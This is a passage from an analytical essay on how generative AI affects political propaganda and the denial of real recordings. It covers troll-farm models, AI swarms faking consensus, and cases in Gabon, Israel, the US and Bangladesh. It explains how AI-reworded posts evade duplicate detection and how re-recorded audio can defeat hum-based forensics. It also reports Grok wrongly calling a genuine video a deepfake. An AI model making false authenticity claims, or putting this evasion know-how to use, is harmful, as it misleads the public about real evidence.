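This is just enough for her to vote for the government. She knows that many good messages are fake, but a good message is still more likely if the government is competent. The trolls therefore raise an incompetent government's support among sceptics from 20% to 60%. If they replaced any more messages, a good one would no longer convince her, and the government would lose every sceptic. The farm therefore does best to leave some genuine messages in place, even when trolls cost nothing.

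Trolls do the opposite with voters who already support the government, sending them fake criticism of it. Suppose these voters will abandon the government only if they think it less than 40% likely to be competent. Without trolls, a bad message would lower their belief to 20%. If trolls replace half of the messages these voters receive with bad ones, a bad message lowers it only to 40%, and they stay. The fake bad news makes real bad news less believable. A minister might similarly discredit a genuine recording of himself by paying for obviously fake ones. This may also help explain why researchers have found troll farms posting on both sides of an argument, which many people interpret as an attempt to stir up conflict.

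Whether trolls change the result depends on the electorate and how good its information is. The table shows an incompetent government's vote share in the invented example when 30% of voters are supporters and 70% are sceptics.

| Genuine messages right | Certainty sceptics need | Certainty supporters need | Vote without trolls | Vote with trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 72% |
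| 90% | 60% | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| 80% | 75% | 25% | 20% | 49% |

In the second row, genuine messages are more reliable. This would hurt an incompetent government without trolls but helps one that has them, because voters put more trust in messages that the trolls can imitate. In the third row, voters are more polarised. Sceptics need stronger evidence, so the trolls can replace fewer messages before favourable messages stop persuading them, and the government narrowly loses. Denter and Ginzburg prove that, in their model, better information always helps the troll farm and greater polarisation always hurts it. They also find that trolls can do some good when genuine messages are so weak that even a competent government would lose, because trolls can rescue that government while an incompetent one still loses.

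Real voters don't know how many of the messages they read are fake. Those who don't suspect any are easier to persuade, because the trolls can send them only good news. The model also has only one troll farm, but a real opposition might run its own. The finding that better information helps the trolls still holds if voters also have evidence that nobody can imitate, such as their own experience.

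The model also suggests a limit to what AI can add. A troll farm uses fewer trolls when they cost money, but once an extra troll is cheap enough, it uses as many as it would if they were free. Where human trolls were already that cheap, using AI to cut their cost further would not help the farm, at least with voters who knew how many trolls there were. AI would help more where trolls used to be too expensive, or where voters had not noticed how common trolls had become.

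### Blaming an aide

If somebody traces the fake accounts to the minister's office, he can say that an aide set them up without telling him. *Plausible deniability* studies this excuse with a formal model of elections. In the model, a politician can commit wrongdoing himself or have an agent do it, but "rogue agents" sometimes do it unasked, so voters who catch an agent may be unable to tell whether the politician was involved. In one equilibrium, they rationally re-elect him, and politicians who expect this are more likely to work through agents.

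An invented example, much simpler than the model, shows one way this can be rational. Of 1,000 politicians, 200 are dishonest, and 60 of those have an aide run a campaign of fake comments. The other 800 are honest, but 80 of them have an aide who runs one without permission. When investigators trace a campaign to an aide, the chance that the politician ordered it is 60 in 140, or 43%. Voters who remove politicians only when guilt is more likely than innocence would keep the politician in office.

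This leniency has a limit, because dishonest politicians will notice it and start using aides. Once more than 80 of them did so, a politician whose aide was caught would more likely be guilty than innocent, and voters would stop accepting the excuse. Voters could also reject the excuse from the start and remove any politician whose aide was caught. Politicians would then have a strong reason to supervise their staff, but the 80 honest ones would lose office for something they had not ordered.

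More openness may not solve the problem. *Plausible deniability* finds that voters' leniency does not rise or fall steadily as government becomes more transparent, so a partial reform might make them more forgiving. Leaders can also deny responsibility without any technology. When Brazilian police filmed an aide to President Temer with a suitcase of cash, prosecutors still had to argue that the aide was acting for Temer.

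AI could make the excuse more believable by letting more people run a campaign. During the 2016 American election, the Internet Research Agency used 400 people to publish almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. An operation of that size pointed to a rich and organised sponsor. If one supporter can now produce as much with a language model, the size of a campaign is much weaker evidence of who was behind it. In the example, if 160 honest politicians had rogue aides instead of 80, the chance that a politician had ordered the campaign would fall from 43% to 27%.

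AI may also add companies between the sponsor and the fake accounts. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib, an investigator at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, said that generative AI was lowering the cost of entry so that many more firms could offer these services. A sponsor could hide behind such a firm, but investigators could seek evidence from its staff and payment records.

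### More propaganda, but is it more persuasive?

The clearest measurement of AI's effect on a real campaign comes from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. It copied articles from other sites almost word for word until September 2023, when it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them with a political slant. The operators carelessly published some of the model's notes to them, including one that described an article's "cynical tone" towards the American government. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Generative propaganda*, used these notes to date the change and compared articles from before and after it.

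The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times that of its busier period before the change, and its articles covered a wider range of topics. AI may not explain the whole increase, because other things, such as the number of staff, may have changed at the same time. In a survey experiment, readers found the articles written with AI about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

Even so, the experiment measured how people reacted to individual articles, not whether the site changed public opinion. Most of the articles probably served to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper when it published an invented story. One such story, that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, and members of Congress repeated it. After the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023, similar ones appeared within months.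 Exposure is less of a setback for the people behind such a site when AI can quickly fill a replacement with articles.

Other evidence of state use is also mostly about output or capacity. Wang's *Generative Propaganda Explained* reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau detected more than 500,000 suspicious posts linked to China in early 2025. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) concludes that China-linked groups can already use Chinese AI tools to gather data and tailor content to individual users, while Russia is likely to lag behind. Neither shows that anyone changed their mind, and the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign is a reason not to assume it. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout.

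Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people, in Taiwan around the January 2024 election and in India that June. In Taiwan, fact-checkers, officials and others who work against propaganda were concerned about attempts to make certain views look more common than they were. AI can help with this by rewording a message so that no two copies match, a technique known as "AIPasta". A troll farm employee could then post a thousand different comments with no more effort than copying one, and Schoch and colleagues' search for identical messages would miss them.

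Indian creators were open about using AI because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Such fears restrain only people whom others can identify. A minister who hires a distant firm through an intermediary has less reason to worry about being sued or losing public trust.

After 93 interviews in six countries, Beacken and colleagues concluded that local political, economic and social conditions did more to shape how elites used generative AI than its technical abilities did. Elites mostly added it to methods they already used, such as bots and crudely edited videos. AI is therefore likely to help most where a ruler already employs propagandists.

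### Swarms and the appearance of agreement

When AI only rewords comments, people still run the accounts. In January 2026, 22 researchers warned in *Science* that AI agents could soon run whole campaigns themselves. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses. The agents need little human supervision and can operate across several platforms.

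Schroeder and colleagues fear above all that swarms will create a "synthetic consensus". People often treat widespread agreement as evidence, which is sensible if those who agree reached their views independently. A swarm could post the same opinion in unrelated online communities, in the style of each, so that even people who dislike one another seem to agree. In a statement published by his university, City St George's, Andrea Baronchelli, one of the 22, described this as a shift from persuading people to manipulating what they think the social norm is.

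The minister's denial would then no longer have to convince anybody. A backbencher in his party might be sure the recording was real, but see what looked like thousands of the party's voters calling it fake and decide it was safer to say nothing. The effect would be weaker on leaders who could pay for proper opinion polls.

Two objections to fears about AI propaganda also apply to swarms. If, as Simon and Altay argue, people already have more to read than they can take in, most of a swarm's posts would probably go unnoticed. This objection is weaker if the aim is to fake agreement, because a backbencher can notice how many people seem to support the minister without reading what they say. Beacken and colleagues complain that researchers too readily assume AI will transform propaganda. This also seems fair, because the evidence for swarms is mostly about their separate abilities, such as writing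 persuasively or coordinating with other agents, not measured changes in public opinion. But the interview studies cannot rule swarms out, especially the one by Daepp and colleagues, who did their fieldwork in 2024, when AI agents were much less capable than they are now.

Schroeder and colleagues are fairly cautious about the harms, which they say depend on how platforms rank posts and make money. They note that people may respond by relying more on established news outlets. They also think even a failed swarm could help its owner, because exposing it would leave people unsure which of the other accounts were real.

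### Dismissing real people as fake

That uncertainty gives officials another excuse to dismiss opposition. A minister facing thousands of angry comments can say that bots wrote them, and one facing a large demonstration can say that AI made the pictures of it.

People are already poor at recognising paid commenters. King and colleagues examined 128 posts by Chinese users accused of belonging to the 50-cent party. About 65% of the posts argued about politics or taunted foreign countries, which the government's real commenters almost never did. The accused included a comedian and Lin Yifu, a former chief economist of the World Bank. The accusers were looking for the wrong signs, so they were probably missing the real commenters too.

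The best-known false claim about a physical crowd came in August 2024, during the American presidential campaign. After thousands of people greeted Vice President Kamala Harris at an airport near Detroit, her opponent, Donald Trump, wrote on social media that nobody had been there and that she had used AI to create the crowd. News organisations could quickly show that this was false because reporters had attended the rally and many people had filmed it from different positions. Trump won the election three months later, but there is no evidence that the claim helped him.

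A crowd at a rally is much harder to deny than a bribe. A bribe may have only two witnesses, who may both be guilty, but thousands of people know they attended the rally and can tell their friends and family. Forging the rally would require hundreds of videos showing the same weather, banners and people at the front. A false claim that the crowd was fake may still give distant supporters a reason to ignore it, but is unlikely to convince many people who live nearby.

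An online movement is easy to dismiss because nobody can see how many people are behind its accounts. The methods researchers use to detect astroturfing could help defend a real movement, as the German vaccination campaign shows, but a dishonest official could also use them to discredit one. If 100,000 real citizens called for his resignation and the test wrongly flagged 1% of them, he could publish a list of 1,000 "coordinated accounts" and say the whole movement was fake. A swarm of AI accounts trained to imitate a grassroots movement would make the test even less useful, because a real movement could no longer show that it was real by how its accounts behaved.

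The minister could even hire a firm to add fake accounts to the campaign against him, wait for researchers to find them, and then announce that foreigners or political rivals had invented the protest. The researchers would be right that the accounts were fake, and the real protesters would have no easy way to show who had paid for them.

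## Whether incumbents gain more than their challengers

The protesters could try the same trick against the minister by buying fake accounts that praise him in an obviously foreign style. Anyone can hire fake supporters or claim that a recording is an AI clone. Cheap forgery helps entrench incumbents only if they gain more from it than their rivals do and the advantage outlasts a single scandal.

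### What office adds to a denial

Incumbents should have more serious wrongdoing to deny, because a minister can sell a contract or order a beating and a challenger has no such powers to abuse. Auditors can compare a padded invoice with the road it paid for, as they did in Brazil, but an order given in a private office may leave no evidence except a recording.

Incumbents can also back up a denial in ways that challengers can't. In Turkey, an official at the state broadcaster and a government laboratory both supported Erdoğan's claim of a montage. Police can find the person who made a recording and seize the phone that holds the original file. Holding office also helps an innocent incumbent, who can rebut a forgery with his official diary, his bodyguards' testimony and coverage on the evening news.

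On the other hand, a forger usually has more to gain from bringing down a minister than from embarrassing a little-known challenger. To see how these effects combine, take an invented example in which genuine recordings expose 40 incumbents and eight challengers in one year. Before voice cloning, all 48 would have lost their careers. Now one in four survives by falsely claiming that the recording is AI-generated. Forgers also frame 30 innocent people on each side, and challengers find it harder to clear their names than incumbents do.

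| | Incumbents | Challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed by genuine recordings | 40 | 8 |
| Careers saved by a false AI claim | 10 | 2 |
| Framed by forgeries | 30 | 30 |
| Careers ended by a forgery | 3 (one in ten) | 10 (one in three) |
| Net change in surviving careers | +7 | −8 |

The incumbents' gain disappears if forgers frame 100 of them instead of 30, or if incumbents are no better than challengers at disproving a forgery. Even then, incumbents do better than challengers, who have fewer true accusations to escape. No real-world estimates of these rates exist, and none of the experiments on false denials compared a politician in office with a challenger.

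### Prosecuting people who share "fakes"

Chesney and Citron worried that prosecutors would enforce a ban on deepfakes for political ends. Several governments have already used broader laws against false information in this way. Turkey's parliament passed one in October 2022. It allows one to three years in prison for trying to cause fear by publicly spreading false information about matters such as security or public order. In November 2023 the journalist Tolga Şardan spent several days in jail under this law after writing about an intelligence report on corruption in the courts. A government office for countering disinformation said no such report existed.

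Russia passed a harsher law in March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, with sentences of up to 15 years for spreading false information about the armed forces. That December, a Moscow court gave the opposition politician Ilya Yashin eight and a half years for a YouTube broadcast about the killing of civilians in Bucha. Russian officials had called the images from Bucha staged. Yashin's sentence gave Russians a reason to keep quiet about the images whether or not they believed the officials, so the government did not need to convince them.

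This is the clearest advantage of office. A challenger can call a recording fake, but cannot jail the person who shared it.

Even so, such a law may not keep a government in power. In April 2018, Malaysia's prime minister, Najib Razak, faced evidence that huge sums from the state fund 1MDB had reached his bank accounts. His government brought in an Anti-Fake News Act that covered images and audio recordings and carried up to six years in prison. A deputy minister had already said that foreign reports about the fund were fake news unless the government had verified them. During the election campaign, police investigated the opposition leader, Mahathir Mohamad, under the Act. Najib's coalition lost the May election, its first defeat since independence, and parliament repealed the law the following year.

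Courts can also limit these powers. In October 2024 an American federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued.

### Gabon, 2018–2019: a president too stiff to be real

In October 2018 President Ali Bongo of Gabon fell ill at an investment conference in Saudi Arabia and stayed abroad for treatment. For months the public saw only a few photographs and a silent video, and some people said he was dead. On 9 December the vice-president announced that Bongo had suffered a stroke but was in good shape.

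Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* explains why many Gabonese doubted the government's account. Bongo's family had held the presidency since 1967. If he became unfit to serve, the constitution required the head of the Senate to take over and an election to follow within 60 days. The ruling party had not settled on a successor, so it had a strong reason to hide a serious illness.

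The government then released a video of Bongo giving his customary New Year's address. It lasted about two minutes, and his face barely moved. Critics noticed that he blinked only about 13 times, less than half the normal rate, and that he spoke differently than he used to. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against him in the previous two elections, said Bongo's eyes moved out of sync with his jaw and called the video a deepfake.

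On 7 January 2019, a week after the address, a small group of soldiers took over the state radio station in Libreville, the capital, and urged people to rise up. Loyal forces defeated them within hours. It was the country's first attempted coup since 1964.

Experts could not settle at the time whether the video was a deepfake. Hany Farid, an American digital forensics specialist, compared the address with older videos of Bongo and told Mother Jones that something did not look right. The detection company Deeptrace Labs thought it was not a deepfake. Both said they could not be certain. Later forensic analyses found no sign of manipulation.

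There is little evidence that suspicion of a deepfake provoked the coup attempt, although people often say it did. In their broadcast, the soldiers said the address had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to do his job, and described him as a sick man whom others were using to keep power. That complaint makes sense only if the man in the video was Bongo. The activist Marc Ona Essangui also distrusted the government, but he thought the video was real and that a stroke could explain how the president looked and spoke. Real footage of a visibly ill ruler, after months of secrecy, could have encouraged plotters long before deepfakes existed.

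The accusation did weaken the government's position. The government had released the video to reassure people and could not prove it was real. The best proof would have been a live public appearance, which Bongo was probably too ill to make. But the damage was limited, since he came home later that month and stayed in power for more than four years. The army overthrew him in August 2023, after a disputed election.

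### Israel, 2026: a prime minister counts his fingers

Some people refused to believe Benjamin Netanyahu was alive even though he was well enough to appear in public. In March 2026, after the assassination of Iran's supreme leader, pro-Iranian accounts claimed that a missile strike had killed or injured the Israeli prime minister, according to TPS-IL's *Netanyahu Takes a Coffee Break to Swipe at Online Death Claims* (2026). A screenshot of a supposed post from his office called his status "unconfirmed", but PolitiFact found no evidence that his office had posted it. In one of his videos, his left hand seemed to have six fingers, which people took as proof that AI had replaced him.

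On 15 March Netanyahu released a video of himself ordering coffee near Jerusalem. He joked that he was dying for it, then held up each hand so viewers could count five fingers. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, people began to doubt the video after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, told a user it was a deepfake. Others thought the lighting and his movements looked wrong. IBTimes UK's *'They Say I'm What?'* reported that the café then confirmed he had been there. On 16 March he posted a second video, of himself chatting with people outdoors, and some users doubted that one too.

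BOOM (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, concluded that the café video had "spectacularly backfired". This may be too strong, because nobody measured how many people the video reassured, and those who weren't reassured were more likely to post about it. Israeli ministers and generals could meet Netanyahu in person, and there is no evidence that the rumour weakened his hold on office.

Still, the episode shows that doubt can be a nuisance to people in power. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at Citizen Lab, which investigates digital threats, said that Netanyahu's need to prove he was alive "shows that the risk cuts both ways". Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) notes that the group had earlier found an Israeli-backed campaign using AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. Nothing links that campaign to the doubts about Netanyahu,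 but foreigners have fair reason to question real footage from a government that circulates fakes abroad.

Netanyahu could keep trying to prove that he was alive because he had a film crew, a press that would report each appearance and bodyguards who made it safe to go out. An opposition leader in hiding could not walk into a café to do the same.

### Michigan, 2026: a clip nobody has authenticated

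In the 2026 American campaigns, some candidates had to respond to recordings without a government behind them. *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race* (Goodwin, 2026) traces one such recording from an obscure internet forum to national news. In November 2025, someone on Reddit posted 25 seconds of audio and named the speaker as Jeremy Moss, a Democratic state senator running for the US House of Representatives. The voice said that the whole purpose of his campaign was to ensure American support for Israel, and that the United States "is not our homeland".

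Few people heard the clip until July 2026, when Aisha Farooqi, one of Moss's opponents in the Democratic primary, posted it on X. Another group added captions claiming that the speaker called the United States a "pawn" of Israel, which he doesn't say in the clip. That version had at least 1.5 million views.

The clip, whose origin was uncertain, affected the Senate race only indirectly, by damaging a candidate whose voice was not on it. On 20 August the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker showed his viewers a post quoting the clip and said that if American Jews kept presenting themselves as devoted to Israel, someone would eventually take action against them. Leaders of both parties condemned the remark. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, had campaigned with Piker and had to distance himself from him.

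Moss said the clip was "either stitched and edited together or just a complete fabrication". Farid, who examined it for The Washington Post with his company's software, found no sign of AI and heard no splices. The file's metadata suggested it was recorded on an iPhone. Henk van Ess, who investigates AI-generated content, ran it through a commercial detector, which did not flag it either. Neither Farid nor van Ess could say who had made the recording or what the speaker had said before and after the clip, and neither tested whether the voice was Moss's.

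A scan that finds no sign of a deepfake is only moderate evidence that a recording is real. A few weeks before Piker's broadcast, Farid said that deepfakes were evading tools he had built, according to WFAE's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

Moss may be lying, or he may be the victim of a forgery or a misleading edit. His denial was vague, because his spokeswoman did not say which statements he disputed. His Republican opponent, Ethan Baker, suggested that Moss might have meant only the false captions. A vague denial makes it hard to catch a candidate in a lie, but it also gives listeners less reason to believe an innocent one.

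Moss still won the August primary. He had 49.2% of the vote, far ahead of Farooqi, when the Associated Press called the race, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jewish candidate Jeremy Moss wins Michigan Democratic primary in 11th District*. The newspaper reported that he won the seat, which another Democrat was vacating, in November. The result cannot show whether the denial helped, since voters may not have heard the clip or may have agreed with it.

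### Texas, 2026: a real call with a false answer

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, disappeared from the campaign for nine days from 30 September. His campaign said he had the flu. On 11 October the right-wing influencer Nick Sortor posted a 47-second recording of a phone call to the Lindner Center of Hope, a psychiatric hospital in Ohio. In the transcript in Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim* (2026), a woman says that Talarico "was just discharged this evening".

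Sortor had not made the call. Rhein Amacher, who says he worked on Trump's 2024 campaign, admitted posing as a cousin called "Tim" and inventing a patient code. Raw Story's *MAGA operative's Talarico denial explodes in his face* (2026) describes the full recording of nearly seven minutes, which the Texas outlet Current Revolt obtained. Sortor's clip came from the end. Just before it, the woman says she can find nobody of that name in the building or among patients discharged in the last four days. Ten seconds later she says he has just left.

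Amacher said that "this evening" meant 10 October, but Talarico was at a concert in Dallas that night and had met voters at a music festival in Austin the day before. The hospital said that it had never treated him. Even Vespa's *The Full Audio of the Talarico-Ohio Mental Health Center Call* (2026), on the conservative site Townhall, acknowledged the conflicting timelines.

Some of Talarico's defenders blamed AI. According to Raw Story's *MAGA's bonkers James Talarico call scheme goes up in smoke* (2026), the editor of the website Jezebel wrote that an account on X had shown the call to be AI-generated before X suspended the account. No analysis accompanied the claim, and Amacher's admission suggests that the call was real and the woman's answer was wrong. She may have misread a record. If Talarico had relied on the AI claim, the longer recording could have made him look like a liar even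 though he was innocent.

Talarico instead offered an alibi through his campaign, which showed reporters eight time-stamped images, apparently from his backyard security camera, that seemed to place him at home from 1 to 8 October, according to a CBS report quoted in Political Wire's *Talarico Releases Video Showing He Was Home* (2026). In Just Mindy's *NYT* (2026), the conservative site Twitchy mocked The New York Times for vouching for images the public could not see. Time stamps can also be forged, so the images are persuasive mainly because they are consistent with the hospital's statement.

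The evidence against the story is strong, but it does not show why the woman said what she did or who, if anyone, planned the episode. A week later, podcast hosts were still weighing theories ranging from a bid for online attention to a trap laid by a campaign, according to Saul's *The James Talarico Scandal That Wasn't* (2026).

In November Talarico became the first Democrat since 1988 to win a Senate election in Texas, as Cobler reported in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (2026). Nobody knows how many votes he lost because of the recording. He was also unusually well placed to answer it, because he had a large campaign staff and national reporters were willing to check his alibi. A town council candidate who also had the flu and the same kind of camera footage might not get anyone to look at it.

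### Who came out ahead

The two American cases show that a candidate outside the government can survive a damaging recording, either by denying it or by disproving it. They are imperfect tests of whether incumbents gain more than challengers, because neither man was running against an incumbent.

Two sitting members of Congress used the same opportunities, and neither needed the powers of office to do so. In August 2026, a surveillance video showed Randy Fine, a Republican from Florida, going through a voter's mailbox while canvassing. Goodwin reports that Fine's office confirmed it was him, but that Fine later told a reporter "it might have been an AI video". Derrick Van Orden, a Republican from Wisconsin, promoted an AI-generated video in which his Democratic challenger called voters "peasants".

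In democracies with independent courts and newspapers, the advantage seems to lie with whoever can best prove or publicise a case. Incumbents are often in that position, but so are rich challengers. Where a ruler controls the police and the courts, the incumbent has a much clearer advantage, although most of it comes from powers the ruler had before AI.

### Whether the excuse wears out

A minister who survives one recording may face another. In the earlier worked example, where forgers framed one innocent official in twenty, a first recording raised the chance of his guilt from 20% to 33%. Each further recording from an independent source doubles the odds again. A second brings the chance to 50%, a third to 67% and a fourth to 80%, and bare denials do not change these figures.

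The excuse should therefore stop working for a minister whom different people keep recording. But a single forger can make ten clips in an afternoon, so ten recordings from one anonymous source may be little better evidence than one. The 37 recordings from Honduras have this weakness.

If politicians overuse the claim "it was AI," the public could come to distrust anyone who says it and still be unsure whether the next recording is real. When officials like Fine blame AI for videos that their own staff have confirmed, listeners learn to ignore such statements. But they will still doubt recordings if they think forgeries are common, and each real forgery in a campaign, such as Van Orden's video, reinforces that belief.

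When guilty politicians dismiss real recordings as fake, they also harm innocent ones, whose only quick defence against a fake is to make the same claim. Governments are harmed too, because their propaganda becomes somewhat less effective and people may doubt them even when they tell the truth. A finance minister filmed saying that the banks are safe needs depositors to believe both that the video is real and that he is right. Rulers therefore have some reason to want recordings to be trustworthy in general, but each would still prefer to be able to deny the ones that implicate him.

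### Voters who give up

General doubt could also protect incumbents even if no one believes them. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Goodwin that people who can't be sure whether a recording is real may stop taking part in politics.

Whether this helps incumbents depends on which voters give up. Suppose 55 of 100 voters want the minister out and 45 want to keep him. If 12 of his opponents stay home in despair, he wins 45 to 43. If both sides lose the same share of their voters, he still loses.

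One experiment suggests that voters' disgust can hurt both sides. Before Mexico's local elections in 2009, Chong, De La O, Karlan and Wantchekon gave voters information about corruption by their local governments. Reports of serious corruption reduced turnout and the vote for both the incumbent party and its challengers. However, those voters learned about the corruption from official audits and were not left wondering whether the evidence was real. Schiff and colleagues' experiments found no sign that a false claim damaged trust in the media more than a plain denial did.

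Discontented voters may also turn on whoever is in power. In 2024, when voice cloning was already cheap, every governing party that faced a national election in a developed country lost vote share, according to an analysis by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times. Inflation probably explains most of these losses, so they are weak evidence about the effect of scandals. But they suggest that any protection deniability gave incumbents was small compared with the harm from rising prices.

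### The missing data on survival

To learn whether the gain lasts, researchers would have to compare officials who blamed AI with those who replied in other ways, following both groups for years and recording when each official lost office or was punished. They would need similar records for challengers, and for scandals from before cheap voice cloning.

No published dataset appears to contain all this. Archigos, a database of national leaders, records when and how each left office, but it ends in 2015 and does not cover leaked recordings. Schiff and Schiff, with Christina Walker, built a database of political deepfakes, but it was designed to catalogue fakes, not to follow the careers of people who falsely blame AI.

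The sample would also have to be much larger than the handful of known cases. Suppose 40% of officials who deny a recording without blaming AI lose office within two years, compared with 30% of those who blame AI. Researchers would need about 350 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Testing whether the benefit of blaming AI was ten points larger for incumbents than for challengers would require roughly four times as many people in total.

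Even a large sample could mislead, because officials choose their own replies. Officials facing the weakest evidence may be the most willing to blame AI, and they would have been more likely to survive anyway. Researchers could reduce this problem by using the fact that good voice cloning reached English before it reached many smaller languages. They could check whether scandals based on recordings became less damaging in each country soon after convincing clones in its language appeared, while scandals based on documents stayed as damaging as before.

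## Who decides whether a recording is genuine

If documents like the invoices in the Brazilian audits expose a minister, it helps him little to claim that AI cloned his voice. AI can forge an invoice too, but the bank and the contractor keep their own copies. AI can therefore make an exposure deniable only when the case depends on a recording, and not even then if other evidence shows that the recording is real.

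How often it fails depends on what examiners can find out and whether people have reason to trust them. One unusually well-documented example comes from Bangladesh.

### Bangladesh, 2024–2025: an order to shoot

Sheikh Hasina had been prime minister of Bangladesh for 15 years when mass protests forced her to flee to India on 5 August 2024. Up to 1,400 people died in the unrest, according to UN investigators. In early March 2025, somebody leaked a recording of a phone call she apparently took on 18 July 2024, at the height of the protests. In it, she says she has given an order, and that her forces will now "use lethal weapons" and shoot wherever they find protesters. The state's surveillance agency, the National Telecommunications Monitoring Centre (NTMC), had recorded the call.

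Hasina had lost power seven months before the leak, so the case cannot show whether a denial keeps a ruler in office. The accusation against her also predated the leak. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) had published *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025) on 12 February. Its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that her government's actions could amount to crimes against humanity.

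The police had also examined the call before the public heard it. DBTech.news' *Audio Allegations* (2025) reports testimony by Tanvir Hasan Zoha, a prosecution investigator, that he seized 69 clips and the call records for three of Hasina's numbers from the NTMC on 23 December 2024. He testified that the police forensic laboratory told him on 16 January that the voices on the July call belonged to Hasina and Sheikh Fazle Noor Taposh, her nephew and then a mayor in Dhaka.

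A voice match is weaker evidence than it used to be. Examiners compare the disputed voice with known samples of the speaker, and developers such as Zyphra build voice clones to pass this kind of comparison. A match can rule out a poor impersonator but not a good clone, so examiners also have to look for signs of editing or synthesis.

### What the mains hum can show

BBC Eye, the BBC World Service's investigations team, sent the leaked recording to the audio specialists Earshot. The BBC's *Ex-Bangladesh leader authorised deadly crackdown, leaked audio suggests* reports that Earshot found no sign of editing and thought it highly unlikely that AI had generated the speech. Its evidence included a faint electrical hum in the recording.

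Mains electricity in Bangladesh alternates about 50 times a second. Equipment plugged into it gives off interference at that frequency, which a nearby recorder picks up as a hum. The hum is a smooth wave, so cutting out a few words usually breaks it at the join, even if the speech still sounds continuous. The frequency also drifts slightly as demand for power changes. If someone has logged the grid's frequency, an examiner can match the drift to a date and time. Earshot found the hum throughout the recording, though the BBC does not mention a comparison with a grid log.

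Earshot also concluded that somebody had probably played the call through a loudspeaker and recorded it again in a room, so much of the hum may come from that room. If so, an unbroken hum would show only that nobody had edited the second recording. A forger could get the same result by playing a cloned conversation through a loudspeaker. Earshot's tests of the speech itself are more useful. It studied the rhythm, intonation and breathing, and found a consistent level of background noise and no traces of synthesis.

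Two other newsrooms commissioned their own checks. Al Jazeera's *'Shoot them'* (2025) relied on forensic experts to look for AI manipulation and on voice matching to identify the callers. *'Shoot directly'*, an investigation by the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, relied on the non-profit Tech Global Institute, which compared both voices with public recordings and found no significant anomalies typical of synthetic speech.

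These checks all examined the same recording from one agency, so they were not fully independent. If someone inside the NTMC had altered the call well enough to fool the first laboratory, the others might have missed the alteration too.

Evidence from outside the file does not have this weakness. The Daily Star obtained documents showing that the call took place on 18 July, on a number that belonged to the Prime Minister's Office and that Hasina had used since at least 2019. Official directories listed Taposh's number. Flight records showed helicopters in the air from 2.10 that afternoon, which fits her remark that operations from the sky had already started. On 19 July the general secretary of her party, the Awami League, told journalists there was a "shoot-at-sight" order.

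A forger working months later could have written a script to fit the helicopters and the public announcement. Faking a matching entry in the telephone records would have been much harder, although those records show only that the two people spoke, not what they said. The newspaper never found a written order.

### What the Awami League said

The Awami League's denials varied. Its spokesperson told the BBC that the party could not confirm whether the recording was authentic, and that it showed no "unlawful intention" anyway. Hasina's son, Sajeeb Wazed Joy, complained on Facebook that the BBC had not explained whether she "genuinely said" the words, according to bdnews24.com's *BBC report is ‘a shameless example of unethical journalism’* (2025). Later in July, the party told Al Jazeera that the recording was "either cherry-picked, doctored or both". One senior official, AFM Bahauddin Nasim,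 told The Daily Star that the audio was "fabricated and AI-generated" and could not count as authentic unless Hasina and Taposh acknowledged it.

Nasim's test would rule out any recording of two guilty people who kept quiet. The party's website set an equally impossible standard in *How the BBC lied to readers about controversial prosecutors* (2025), objecting that Earshot had written "highly unlikely" instead of "impossible". Careful examiners almost never call a forgery impossible, so a politician who demands certainty can almost always object to their findings.

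The same statement made a better point about the clip's source, accusing the prosecutors of supplying it and citing a Facebook post in which the chief prosecutor said his team had recovered the audio. The post shows that the prosecutors had a copy, not that they gave it to the BBC. But they wanted a conviction, which was a fair reason to ask for outside tests. Fake recordings of Hasina also existed. The Quint, an Indian news site, found an AI-generated clip of her promising action against Islamist terrorists with the help of India's prime minister.

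By the autumn Hasina herself had moved to a different defence, telling the news agency AFP that the audio had been "taken out of context", according to Asia News Network's *Ousted Bangladeshi prime minister Sheikh Hasina refuses to apologise*. Joy later argued that Hasina had authorised lethal force only against armed and violent protesters. Both arguments imply that she spoke the words. An accused person can first call a recording fake and later claim to have meant something else, but each change gives listeners another reason to doubt the first answer.

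### A genuine call, misread

On 17 November 2025, Bangladesh's International Crimes Tribunal sentenced Hasina to death in her absence. Her state-appointed lawyer, Amir Hossain, had told the judges that AI had generated the calls. The tribunal replied that he had given no grounds for this claim and that the police laboratory had found the calls genuine, as Islam and Rubel reported in *Ousted Bangladesh PM Sheikh Hasina sentenced to death for crimes against humanity* (2025).

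The journalist David Bergman, writing in The Daily Star's *Evidence strong* (2025), thought the evidence justified a conviction but criticised the trial. Hossain had not had the calls independently tested, and he had neglected a much better argument, which was about what Hasina meant.

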